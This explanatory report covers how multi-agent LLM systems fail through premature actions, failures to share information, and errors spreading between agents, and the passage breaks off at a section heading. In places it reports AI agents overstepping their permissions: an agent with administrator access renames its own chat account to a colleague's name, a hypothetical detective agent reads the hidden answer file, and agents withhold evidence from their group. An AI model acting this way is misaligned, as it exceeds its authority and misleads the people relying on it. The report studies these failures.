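# Premature action and error propagation in multi-agent AI systems, and how agents are monitored

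## What a multi-agent system is and how one agent can make it fail

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages or share resources while they work on a common task. An agent here is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that chooses actions in pursuit of a task. It might send a message, search the web, run code or edit a file. Ordinary software around the model assembles the text it reads at each step, carries out the tool calls it writes, and keeps track of the current state of the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness.

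A group of agents becomes a system when the agents use each other's output. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Messages Go Wrong* that, across the various software frameworks for such systems, a request, an observation or a piece of evidence from one agent may become the input to a later step. An agent can therefore spoil work that it did not do itself.

People accept this risk because some work divides well. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had agents repair a piece of software in parallel and calls this trivial as long as each agent can pick a different failing test to work on. The software engineer Osmani adds in *The Code Agent Orchestra* that an agent that sees only the database file writes better database code than one that has to handle the entire project.

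### The detective game

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) describes a game similar to *Guess Who* that is small enough to show the whole problem. A program creates a line-up of suspects and gives each one random attributes from a fixed list, such as a brown or black hat, a happy or sad mood, and a bronze or silver watch. It then picks one suspect at random as the culprit. The agents are detectives who win or lose together.

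In the symmetric version, where all agents have the same moves, every agent sees the full description of every suspect but isn't told who the culprit is. Each agent receives a different set of three facts about the culprit. The agents take turns in a fixed order, and on its turn an agent may share one of its facts, skip, or accuse a suspect. The first accusation, right or wrong, ends the game for everyone, and the other agents can't vote on it or object. The game also ends if the agents reach the turn limit without making an accusation.

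The written instructions ask the agents to find the culprit in as few rounds as possible. They also tell each agent to accuse only when it is sure, and they warn that a wrong accusation costs points. Nothing in the program enforces this caution: an agent that is guessing can accuse just as easily as one that has worked out the answer. (The agents actually read about a "winner" who is to receive an award. Barbi and colleagues changed the wording after the models struggled with talk of suspects and culprits, possibly because of their safety training.)

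Barbi and colleagues also describe such systems in general terms. There is a group of agents, a shared task *T*, and a channel *C*, which is the record of messages that the agents read before they act. Agent number *i* has private knowledge *K*ᵢ and a set of actions *A*ᵢ that it can take. At turn *j* it draws its next action from a probability distribution:

P(action = *a* | *K*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ, *T*)

The chance that an agent takes a given action depends on what it privately knows, what the channel holds at that moment, and the task. The agent acts on partial information because a fact that only another agent knows cannot influence its action until that fact reaches the channel.

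In the detective game, nearly all the attributes have two possible values, so an innocent suspect matches three given facts about one time in eight. The published experiments used twenty suspects, so an agent relying on its own three facts must choose between the culprit and, on average, two or three innocents (19/8 ≈ 2.4). Three more facts from another agent would reduce the expected number of innocents to about 0.3 (19/64). Very early in the game, the group as a whole usually has enough facts to identify the culprit, but a single agent usually doesn't.

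A workflow fixes which agent reads whose output, and in what order. The detective game's workflow is very simple, since every agent reads everything and they take turns in a circle. Zhou and colleagues compare flat, sequential and hierarchical workflows. In the usual sense of these terms, each agent in a sequential workflow works on what the previous one handed over, while in a hierarchical workflow one agent assigns the work and collects the results. Magentic-One, one of the systems whose failures Wang and colleagues study, is hierarchical: an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and an agent that operates the command line. A flat workflow has no agent in charge, and the detective game is closest to this type.

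### Three ways to harm the group

An agent can end the task too early. Suppose one detective knows that the culprit has a brown hat, a silver watch and a sad mood. Suspects 4 and 11 both fit, but suspect 4 wears a green shirt and suspect 11 wears a pink one. Another detective knows that the culprit's shirt is green but has not yet had a turn. If the first detective accuses suspect 11 now, the group loses the game. Accusing suspect 4 would win the game but would still be a guess. Either accusation is a premature action, meaning that the agent acts before it has the information to justify the act, while the group could still supply that information.

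An agent can also put a false claim into the channel. In the symmetric game this can't happen through sharing, because the agent only types the number of a fact on its list and the program posts the fact itself. Barbi and colleagues' asymmetric version has less protection against false claims. Of its two players, Accuser knows only what the culprit looks like, and Intel knows only what each suspect looks like. Accuser asks questions, and Intel either answers yes or no or names an attribute value and lists every suspect who has it.

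Barbi and colleagues print one of these games nearly move by move. Accuser is looking for someone with blue eyes, a brown hat and a sad mood. Intel's lists show that only suspects 3 and 8 have blue eyes and that suspect 8 wears a black hat, which leaves suspect 3. Intel's list of happy suspects omits suspect 3, which implies that suspect 3 is sad, because the game has only two moods. A few turns later, Accuser asks whether suspect 3 is sad, and Intel answers no, contradicting its own list. If Accuser believes this answer, it will rule out the only suspect who fits.

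*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that a person might question a dubious result, whereas an LLM agent typically accepts it as a valid premise for its own work. Problems can also arise when the sender has made no mistake. Zhou and colleagues describe messages that lose part of their evidence in transit but still look well formed, so the receiving agent carries on with no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

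One agent can also use up or alter a resource that all the agents share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish the same lake. Each agent submits its monthly catch privately, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). The remaining fish then double in number, up to the lake's original stock, but the stock doesn't grow back once it has collapsed. If the lake starts with 100 tons and each agent takes 10, then 50 tons remain and the lake fills up again. If one agent takes 40 tons while the others still take 10 each, only 20 tons remain. They double to 40, and the next month the other four agents would empty the lake by taking their usual 10 tons each.

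Agents can also alter each other's work in more ordinary ways. When Anthropic's agents moved from separate tests to compiling the Linux kernel, a single giant job, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes.

Harm to shared things is often harder to repair than harm done in conversation. If the detectives have only talked, one can wipe the channel and let them start over. Barbi and colleagues call such a state reversible and contrast it with the lake, where agents can repeat the discussion but cannot return the fish. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and waited for an answer that never came.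 Restoring the agent's own state would leave the account renamed. A person could change the name back by hand, so "irreversible" is a slightly strong word, but the effects of such an action remain when one restores only the agents.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable computers have long used separate words for the stages of a system going wrong. The standard source, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), defines a *failure* as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Wang and colleagues apply these terms to LLM agents with little change. In their version, a fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in state, and a failure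 is a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver.

Suppose an agent in the detective game misreads the line-up and takes suspect 11's pink shirt for a green one. The misreading is the fault. The agent's resulting belief that suspect 11 fits all the facts is the error, which has not yet harmed the group. The failure occurs when the agent wrongly accuses suspect 11 and the game ends.

Avizienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause a failure. Before our agent's next turn, another detective may share that the culprit has red shoes. Suspect 11's shoes are white, so the agent drops its theory and the error disappears without causing harm. Anyone who wants to catch a bad run in time has to do so after the state goes wrong and before the task is lost.

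The cause is "adjudged or hypothesized" because somebody has to decide what it is, and people can reasonably disagree. One analyst would blame the misread shirt, while another would blame the rule that lets a single agent end the game without asking anyone, because under a different rule the same misreading would have been harmless. These two faults call for different repairs.

With several agents, the same event can also have two of these names, depending on where one draws the boundary. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a chain in which a fault produces an error, the error leads to a failure, and the failure of one component causes a fault in the next. Intel's wrong answer about suspect 3's mood is a failure by Intel, whose whole job was to give correct answers, and an external fault for Accuser. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026)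 likewise treats the failure of a server that provides a tool as an external fault for the agent that called the tool.

Sources differ on the order of these terms. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that their meanings vary between standards, and follows the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which the error comes first and a fault is its manifestation in software. Wang and colleagues' work on LLM agents puts the fault first. In this report, "fault" always means the cause when applied to agents.

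### Two meanings of "rogue"

Barbi and colleagues call an agent rogue if it brings noise into the communication and causes the whole system to fail. The term does not imply bad intent. The detective who accuses too early is rogue in this sense, and so is Intel when it contradicts its own list, though both are trying to win.

Security specialists use "rogue agent" in a more sinister sense. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, put "Rogue Agents" on its list of the ten main risks of agentic applications. The announcement of the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), associates the term with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and cites an incident at the coding company Replit. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* paraphrases the entry as compromised or misaligned agents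 that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. A language model's motives are hard to establish, but one can check whether an agent did something it was not permitted to do. *Rogue agents*, a training lesson by the security vendor Snyk, includes departure from "authorized scope" in its definition.

Whether an agent made a mistake is a separate question from whether it had permission to act. Wang and colleagues define a task by both its desired outcome and its authorized actions. A run completes the task if the outcome holds at the end, but it complies with policy only if every action was also authorized. A detective that accuses the wrong suspect has made a mistake but has not overstepped, because accusing is one of its three permitted moves. If a detective had access to the computer that runs the game, it could open the file that contains the culprit's number and accuse the right suspect.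 The group would win, but the agent would have overstepped. The agent that renamed its account both overstepped and made a mistake, since it changed a user directory that it had no right to change and then wrote to the wrong person.

An agent that is about to make a mistake may well show uncertainty, but one that oversteps may be sure of what it is doing, so a monitor that looks only for uncertainty could miss it.

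Most of the experiments described below are about agents that make mistakes. The wider research also covers deliberate attacks, which Zhou and colleagues count among its main subjects so far. The incidents of 2026, in which groups of agents took actions that nobody had authorized, are first a matter of permission, whether or not the agents had the facts right.

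## Why an agent acts before the group has enough information

A detective with three facts about the culprit can use its turn to accuse someone or let the game continue. An accusation might win immediately, but if the detective shares a fact or skips, the next player may post the fact that separates the last two suspects. Premature actions result from choices like this one, and in the detective game one can calculate the value of the next fact.

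### The value of another fact

Call *q* the chance that an innocent suspect happens to match every fact the agent knows. The culprit always matches. If *k* innocents match too, a random pick among the matching suspects is right with probability 1/(*k* + 1). Averaging this over all possible values of *k*, with *n* innocents in the line-up, gives

P(right) = [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺¹] / [(*n* + 1)*q*]

With twenty suspects, *n* = 19. If every attribute has two equally likely values, each new fact halves *q*, so *q* is 1/8 with three facts, 1/64 with six and 1/512 with nine.

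| Facts known | Innocents who also match, on average | Chance that a guess is right | Chance that only the culprit matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 37% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 58% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 75% | 55% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 86% | 74% |
| 9 | 0.04 | 98% | 96% |

The calculation assumes that the attributes are independent, that the agent reads the line-up correctly, and that it knows nothing about the culprit beyond the facts. Some attributes in the game have three values, so a fact can rule out more suspects and a guess is somewhat safer than the table shows. An agent that misreads the descriptions will do worse.

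An agent can count how many suspects fit the facts it has, so it doesn't have to rely on averages. In about 8% of games, three facts leave only the culprit, and the agent can accuse at once without being premature. If two suspects fit, a guess is right half the time. One more fact has an even chance of removing the innocent one, which raises the overall chance of a correct guess to 75%.

Whether this improvement justifies the delay depends on the stakes. Suppose a win is worth *W* points, a wrong accusation costs *L* points, and waiting for the next fact costs *c* points. If that fact raises the chance of being right from *p* to *p*′, waiting is better when

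(*p*′ − *p*)(*W* + *L*) > *c*

With *W* and *L* both at 100, it is worth accepting a delay penalty of roughly 40 points to get the fourth fact, but less than 4 points to get the ninth. The agents in the detective game have to make this trade-off without the numbers. They are told to be both fast and certain, and each agent must decide how to weigh one against the other.

Waiting also lets another player accuse first, perhaps wrongly, but this risk matters little. Suppose two suspects fit the facts and the next player has a 5% chance of making a rash accusation, which would be right 37% of the time. Waiting one turn for another fact still wins about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing now. So when a language model accuses after three facts, it is more likely to have misjudged its chances than to have made a good trade of accuracy for speed.

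On the last turn, waiting can't bring in any more information. Barbi and colleagues measure success as the share of games in which the agents identify the culprit, so running out of turns counts as a loss, just as a wrong accusation does. They also report precision, which is how often the accusation was correct in games where an agent made one. A low success rate with high precision would suggest that agents wait too long. The turn limit is adjustable in their program, and they note that it affects how the agents behave, but in their main experiments they kept it fixed and varied the number of suspects.

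### Why more agents make it worse

Even a fairly careful group has many chances to make a premature accusation. If each turn carries an independent 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one in twenty turns is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To bring that total down to 5%, the chance per turn would have to fall to about 0.25%. The 5% per turn is only an illustration. In a real game the chance would change as facts accumulate, since an accusation that rests on fifteen posted facts is hardly premature.

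In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study the general case of a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same, and only one of them had to think it was a good idea.

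In their model, all the members want what is best for the group. The step has a true value *V*\*, which is the same whoever takes it. Each member sees only *V*\* plus a random error, and acts if the result looks positive. If *V*\* is in fact negative, a single member wrongly acts with probability

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)

where *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the errors. The chance that at least one of *N* members acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

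If an action's true value is −1 and each member's estimate has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, a single member will mistakenly estimate a positive value and act 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member does so is 58% in a group of five and 82% in a group of ten, even though no member is reckless or biased. If the five members averaged their estimates, the average would be positive only about 1% of the time. But the group's action depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of five estimates tends to be too high.

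Members who understand this can protect the group without communicating, by acting only when their estimate of a step's value exceeds a threshold above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for the case in which true values also follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. It is 0.54 for two members and 1 for four. With four members, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 from about 50% to about 9%. A step worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time, because any one of the four can take it. "Accuse only when you are sure" roughly expresses such a threshold in words. To set the threshold properly, each agent would need to know how many others there are and that they follow the same rule.

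The model fits the detective game in that any detective can end the game, the others can't object, and all of them want to win. The fit is imperfect because the value of an accusation differs between detectives and changes during the game as facts reach the channel. A detective who has narrowed the field to one suspect can make a much better accusation than one who still has four.

The assumption of independent errors is the most doubtful. Agents that run on the same model and read the same messages will often misjudge a situation in the same way. If the five members always made identical errors, the group would go wrong as often as one member alone, 16% of the time. If half the variance of their errors came from a source common to all five, the group would go wrong about 41% of the time. Correlation therefore weakens the curse, but when all the agents make the same mistake, none of them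 is in a position to correct it.

The same difficulty affects voting. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, point out that errors cancel in a majority vote only while the votes are independent, and that agents who talk to each other influence each other's answers. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) applies this to agent groups' records of their discussions. If three agents repeat a claim that they all took from one message, the record shouldn't present the number of agents as evidence for the claim.

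Bostrom and colleagues' first remedy is for members to share their data and reasoning before anybody acts. This would be enough in the detective game, since the facts together nearly always identify the culprit. But it only works if the agents share, and people are surprisingly bad at sharing information.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists study the problem with a kind of task called a hidden profile. Every member of a group receives some common information that favours a wrong option, along with some facts that nobody else has. The group can find the right option only by combining their private facts.

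Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had university students choose a student body president in groups of four. Candidate A had eight positive attributes, and candidates B and C had four each. In one condition, everybody read the complete profiles. In another, each student read only two of A's eight good points but all four of his bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. Together, the four students still had all the information they needed to see that A was best, but they didn't bring it out in discussion, and the groups chose the candidate most members had preferred at the start.

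Stasser and Titus explain this partly by probability. A fact enters the discussion if at least one person mentions it, so facts that more people know are more likely to come up. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. (The formula is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.) People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already favour, partly because others expect them to argue for it.

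In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everybody already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

The human difficulty is partly one of memory. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) lists information overload and selective recall among the causes that earlier research reported. One might expect language models to do better here, since an agent can have its private facts in its context every time it writes a message.

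Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks like the worst choice.

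Each agent also has one fact of its own. One knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, they could work out that the bridge will flood. A third agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway. No agent can conclude much from its own fact alone, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

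The researchers created three of the tasks and took five from studies of people. GPT-4.1 generated another 200 candidates, and 57 of them passed a filter. A task passed if, before any discussion, agents with all the facts answered correctly at least 80% of the time and agents with only some of the facts did so at most 20% of the time. If a group fails one of these tasks, it is therefore unlikely that the puzzle was too hard.

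Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. When information was divided among the agents, their answers after discussion were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with complete information. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%, but that was still 31 points below its score when it had all the information. GPT-5-Nano's answers did not improve after discussion. Models that did well on their own did not reliably do well in groups, where several versions of GPT-5 did no better than smaller models such as GPT-4.1-Mini.

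Human groups also fell short, but by less. On the three hand-made tasks, people went from 12.5% correct before discussion to 38.5% after it, and people with full information reached 60.4%. GPT-4.1 went from 0.8% to 23.3%, and reached 73.3% with full information. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for people and a little under a third for the model.

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Mansuri and colleagues ran nine models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, in August and September 2026 and found that discussion produced large gains on HiddenBench. They also found several ways the newer models still keep facts from each other, described below.

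### More time and better instructions

Giving agents more time before they decided did not bring their accuracy close to the score with full information. Li and colleagues varied the number of discussion rounds for GPT-4.1 on the three hand-made tasks. Accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 20.0% after ten, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty. Even the best result was 50 points below the score with full information. They suggest that a long discussion entrenches a wrong consensus, though the margins of error are wide enough that the drop at twenty rounds could be chance. *Consilience* (2026) argues that extra rounds alone don't guarantee better reasoning, and that a group with divided information needs some way to decide when to draw out missing evidence and when to end the discussion.

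Larger groups did worse on the whole. Discussion added 35 points to accuracy with three agents, 25 with four and less than one with seven. The decline wasn't smooth, since six agents did better than five. Each group size also had different tasks, and every size except four agents had only five to seven tasks.

Instructions helped somewhat. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. An agent told to share can still leave things out.

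Li and colleagues also told some agents to argue against the others, to try to break up early agreement. One such agent in a group of four roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy, from 23.3% to 49.2%, but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Disagreement seems to help a group that settles too soon, but it can do serious harm to one that was already exchanging facts properly.

### Failing to share, to ask and to use

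A group can decide wrongly because its agents didn't share the facts, or because they heard the facts and drew the wrong conclusion. Li and colleagues separated these causes by automatically adding all of each agent's information to its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. When an extra agent only summarised what the others had already disclosed, the scores were 24.1% and 71.3%. The models could evidently reason well enough once they had the facts, so most of the trouble was that agents didn't share them.

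(The starting points are a little odd. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% over all 65 tasks, so 17.3% is very low for a subset that consists mostly of randomly drawn ones. The improvement is too large to be an accident, but its exact size may not carry over to other tasks.)

Agents can easily share everything they know when each has one private fact. When an agent holds a long manual, sending all of it is impractical, so another agent has to ask for the relevant part. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave one agent an error code and another a table of 16 or 64 service decisions. The agents could deliver only 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the second agent sent as much of the table as would fit, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When the first agent sent the code beforehand, they answered all 100 correctly.

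Letting agents ask questions doesn't ensure that they will. Google's Gemma-4-E4B left the error code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 of the 50 right, compared with 37 when the other agent only sent what fitted. Asking also isn't always necessary. When Chu and Shen encoded the table compactly enough to fit in the message, the larger Qwen model did equally well without a question.

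*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), which is about agents that see different views of the same maze, argues that agents need to recognise their own uncertainty and interpret that of others. Agents can state their degree of confidence in very few words, but Chu and Shen show that this can't always replace sharing the facts themselves. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever connector it has seen. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, even repeatedly, but they would know whether the delivery matches the order if they exchanged the connector types.

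In a test with such product specifications, an optimal rule for combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications gave 60. Similarly, two detectives who each announce that they are 37% sure would do much better to post their facts.

Agents can also fail to use a message that contains everything they need. Chu and Shen sent the larger Qwen model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compact form. It answered 22 of 25 cases correctly when it could reason for up to 4,096 tokens, and all 25 when the limit was raised to 32,768, so the three errors came from the lower limit.

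### Agreeing too soon

Sometimes an agent has a reason to doubt the others but goes along with them anyway. Mansuri and colleagues measured this by asking each agent for its answer twice in every round, once publicly and once in a separate query hidden from the other agents. They do not claim that the private answer is what the model really believes. They count an agent as withholding when its private answer from the previous round disagrees with the majority it sees, but it now publicly states the majority's answer.

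They use three rates to predict when a group can recover from a wrong majority. The withholding rate is *c*. The rate *a* measures how often an agent that withholds also gives the majority's answer in private. The rate *γ* measures how much more often agents who meet disagreement move from a wrong answer to the right one than the other way. When nearly everybody is wrong, open disagreement wins over new agents at a rate of (1 − *c*)*γ*, while conformity loses them at a rate of *ca*. The correct minority grows only if the gains exceed the losses, which means that *c* has to stay below a critical value:

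*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

For instance, with *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the critical value is about 55%. A group that withholds a larger share of its disagreements will lose its correct minority, even though voicing a disagreement usually leads to the right answer.

In experiments by Mansuri and colleagues, discussion helped less the further a group's withholding rate rose above its critical value. This held for their own hidden-profile task, HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnoses, but the pattern was unclear for a set of multi-step questions. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Forcing agents to withhold every time nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. Forcing them never to withhold helped only one of the four models tested, GPT-4o-mini. The other three already said the same thing in public as in private.

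Models that reason at length before they answer voiced disagreement more readily than the others, but they also privately adopted the majority's answer more often. They tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold facts that supported the correct one. The older and weaker GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. When Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in the same models, the gain from discussion rose. Groups may therefore not pool their facts better just because each agent is more capable.

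Li and colleagues tried a two-stage procedure that is the nearest thing to an instruction to wait. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then sum up the strongest evidence and what is still uncertain before voting. On the same 18 tasks as before, GPT-4.1 went from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini-2.5-Flash from 17.3% to 72.7%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite from 4.3% to 74.3%. The procedure postpones the decision, but it also makes agents share facts and look for objections, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Extra rounds achieved little by themselves, so the delay probably helps mainly because of what the agents do in the meantime.

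## How one agent's error reaches the final result

Agents benefit from sharing facts only if the facts are correct. When one agent posts a false claim to a shared channel, every agent that reads it may build on it. Error propagation is the spread of one agent's error to the inputs, beliefs and outputs of other agents, and each step can look normal.

### From a smudged digit to a unanimous report

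For example, four agents might help a factory schedule an order. The first reads a scanned contract to find how long the supplier needs. The digit is smudged and could be a 3 or an 8. The agent assigns a probability of about 70% to 3 and enters a lead time of 3 weeks on a form. The correct digit is 8.

The second agent plans production. It has the form but not the scan, so it schedules assembly for week four. The third agent hires temporary workers for week four and mentions in its report that the parts will have arrived by then. The fourth agent collects the three reports and writes a recommendation for the manager. Since all the reports agree on the date, it calls the date well confirmed.

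Only the first agent misread anything. The others handled the input they had correctly, but their work made the mistake more damaging and harder to spot.

The fourth agent's reasoning would be sound if the reports were independent. Suppose 3 and 8 were equally likely to begin with, and three agents each read the scan separately with a 70% chance of getting it right. If all three reported a 3, the chance that it really was a 3 would be

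0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

But only one agent read the scan, so the chance is still 70%. Researchers who study agents that exchange formal probabilities call this mistake "data incest". *Diffusion as Prior Construction* traces it to unknown correlations in the information that agents reuse and links it to overconfidence. The fourth agent could avoid the mistake if each report recorded where its figure came from.

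### What happens to the doubt

The first agent was 30% unsure of the digit, but the form had nowhere to record that doubt. An agent that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure both write "3". Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that doubt is lost this way at most handoffs between agents, because the next agent needs a definite search query, tool call or number to continue. They call this confidence laundering. An uncertain decision becomes a tidy entry, and the tidiness makes it look as if somebody had checked it.

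A later agent can still estimate the risk itself. For example, the production planner might notice that three weeks is unusually fast for this supplier, but it can't tell from the form that the digit was smudged.

In *Lost in Communication*, Emde, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how well one agent's uncertainty is preserved when another agent, the orchestrator, relays its reply. They applied four standard uncertainty estimators to both agents, using three open-weight models on tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the content of the relayed message was fixed.

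This makes sense because such estimators measure a model's confidence in its own output. A model that copies "3 weeks" from the message above it is likely to be confident in that output, even if the figure was a guess. Anyone who monitors only the orchestrator could therefore see high confidence in an answer that another agent guessed.

The first agent could express its doubt, for instance as "probably 3 weeks, but the scan is hard to read". Agents tend to gradually drop such wording as they retell it. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes an experiment with ten texts that scored from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. Each text went through 100 separate chains of 100 agents, which had a neutral instruction to pass it on. All the texts drifted towards a score of about 4.4.

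Retelling made the hedged texts more assertive and the assertive ones less so, which makes guesses and well-founded claims harder to tell apart. Few real workflows retell a message 100 times, so the practical question is how much of this drift happens in the first few steps.

One remedy is to send a measure of confidence with each answer. Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang propose this in *DebUnc* for debates between agents, where confident-sounding wrong answers often mislead the others. They either add each agent's confidence to the text that the others read or change how much weight the receiving model gives to that agent's words. Shi and colleagues found that downstream models were less overconfident when they received some signal of uncertainty, and this held for every model they tried.

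Shi and colleagues also think that a single number leaves out too much. The planner can't determine from "70%" alone whether to look at the scan again, phone the supplier or look for a second contract. They would rather pass on some of the first model's internal state, which they call latent uncertainty.

In the paper's test of this, a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered the same questions several times, and the spread of its answers measured its uncertainty. The internal state predicted this spread better than the answer alone, a confidence score or a written note did. This is a modest test for a position paper's main proposal. The method may also require access to the models' internals, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

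An easier option in the factory would be to write "digit unclear, 3 or 8". That note gives the reason for the doubt, which a percentage leaves out. Chu and Shen likewise point to intrinsic limits on what reported probabilities can convey.

### Calculating how far an error spreads

Some errors disappear after one hand-off, while others reach the final answer. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to predict which errors will reach it, using a model called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA). They measure how each agent reacts to a change in its input, then calculate how the whole workflow should respond.

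The measurements come from pairs of runs. The agents answer the same question twice, with the same models, workflow and settings, but in the second run a language model has added an error to the material, such as a wrong date. Another model, the observer, compares what each agent read and wrote in the two runs and scores the differences from 0 to 1 in four categories: factual errors, hallucination (made-up content), unfaithfulness to sources, and irrelevance to the task. The clean run doesn't have to be correct, because REPA only tracks how much the injected error changes what the agents read and write.

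For each agent, Yu and colleagues then estimate two tables of numbers. The input map *A* describes how strongly a change in the original material, or in the messages of earlier agents, shows up in what this agent reads. The response map *M* describes how much of that change shows up in what it writes:

*x*ᵢₙ = *A* *f*  and  *x*ₒᵤₜ = *M* *x*ᵢₙ

Here *f* lists the changes in the original material and in the messages that feed into the agent. Each *x* has four entries, one per category. An agent that tends to reject false information has small numbers in *M*. The table also has entries that connect different categories, since a hallucination in the input may lead to a factual error in the output. Yu and colleagues fit both tables by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large coefficients, and don't allow negative values.

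As an example with single numbers, suppose three agents work in a chain and each reads only the previous agent's message, so *A* is 1. If each agent passes on 0.8 of an error, the final output contains 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51 of it. If the middle agent passes on only 0.3, the final output contains 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.19.

Now suppose the third agent also reads the first agent's message directly and gives each of the two messages half the weight. If every agent passes on 0.8 of the error, the direct path contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the path through the middle agent contributes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26, for a total of about 0.58. Replacing the middle agent with the careful one reduces the total only to about 0.42, because much of the error bypasses that agent.

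REPA performs this sum over every path in the workflow. For each connection from agent *u* to agent *v*, it multiplies *v*'s response map by the part of *v*'s input map that deals with *u*'s messages. These products form a large table *W*. Multiplying *W* by itself gives the effects along paths with two connections, a third factor gives those with three, and so on. The predicted change in the final output is

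*ŷ* = *C* (*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ) *M* *B* *z*

In this formula, *z* is the measured change at the source, and *B* passes it to the inputs of the agents that read it. *M* contains the response maps of all the agents. The identity matrix *I* represents paths with no further connection, *L* is the number of connections in the longest path, and *C* selects the final answer. The formula still works when the connections form loops, because Yu and colleagues treat each call to an agent as a separate step and allow only a fixed number of rounds.

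The formula simplifies what agents do. It adds up the effects from different paths and never lets them cancel, but in a vote among three agents, it takes two wrong votes to change the outcome. The formula also treats the workflow as fixed. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) points out that uncertain input can change how agents divide a task and which agent gets which part, so the disturbed run may take a completely different course.

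A large predicted change doesn't necessarily mean a high chance of failure, because improvements count as changes too. For example, a false date might make an agent look more closely and fix an older mistake.

### How good the predictions are

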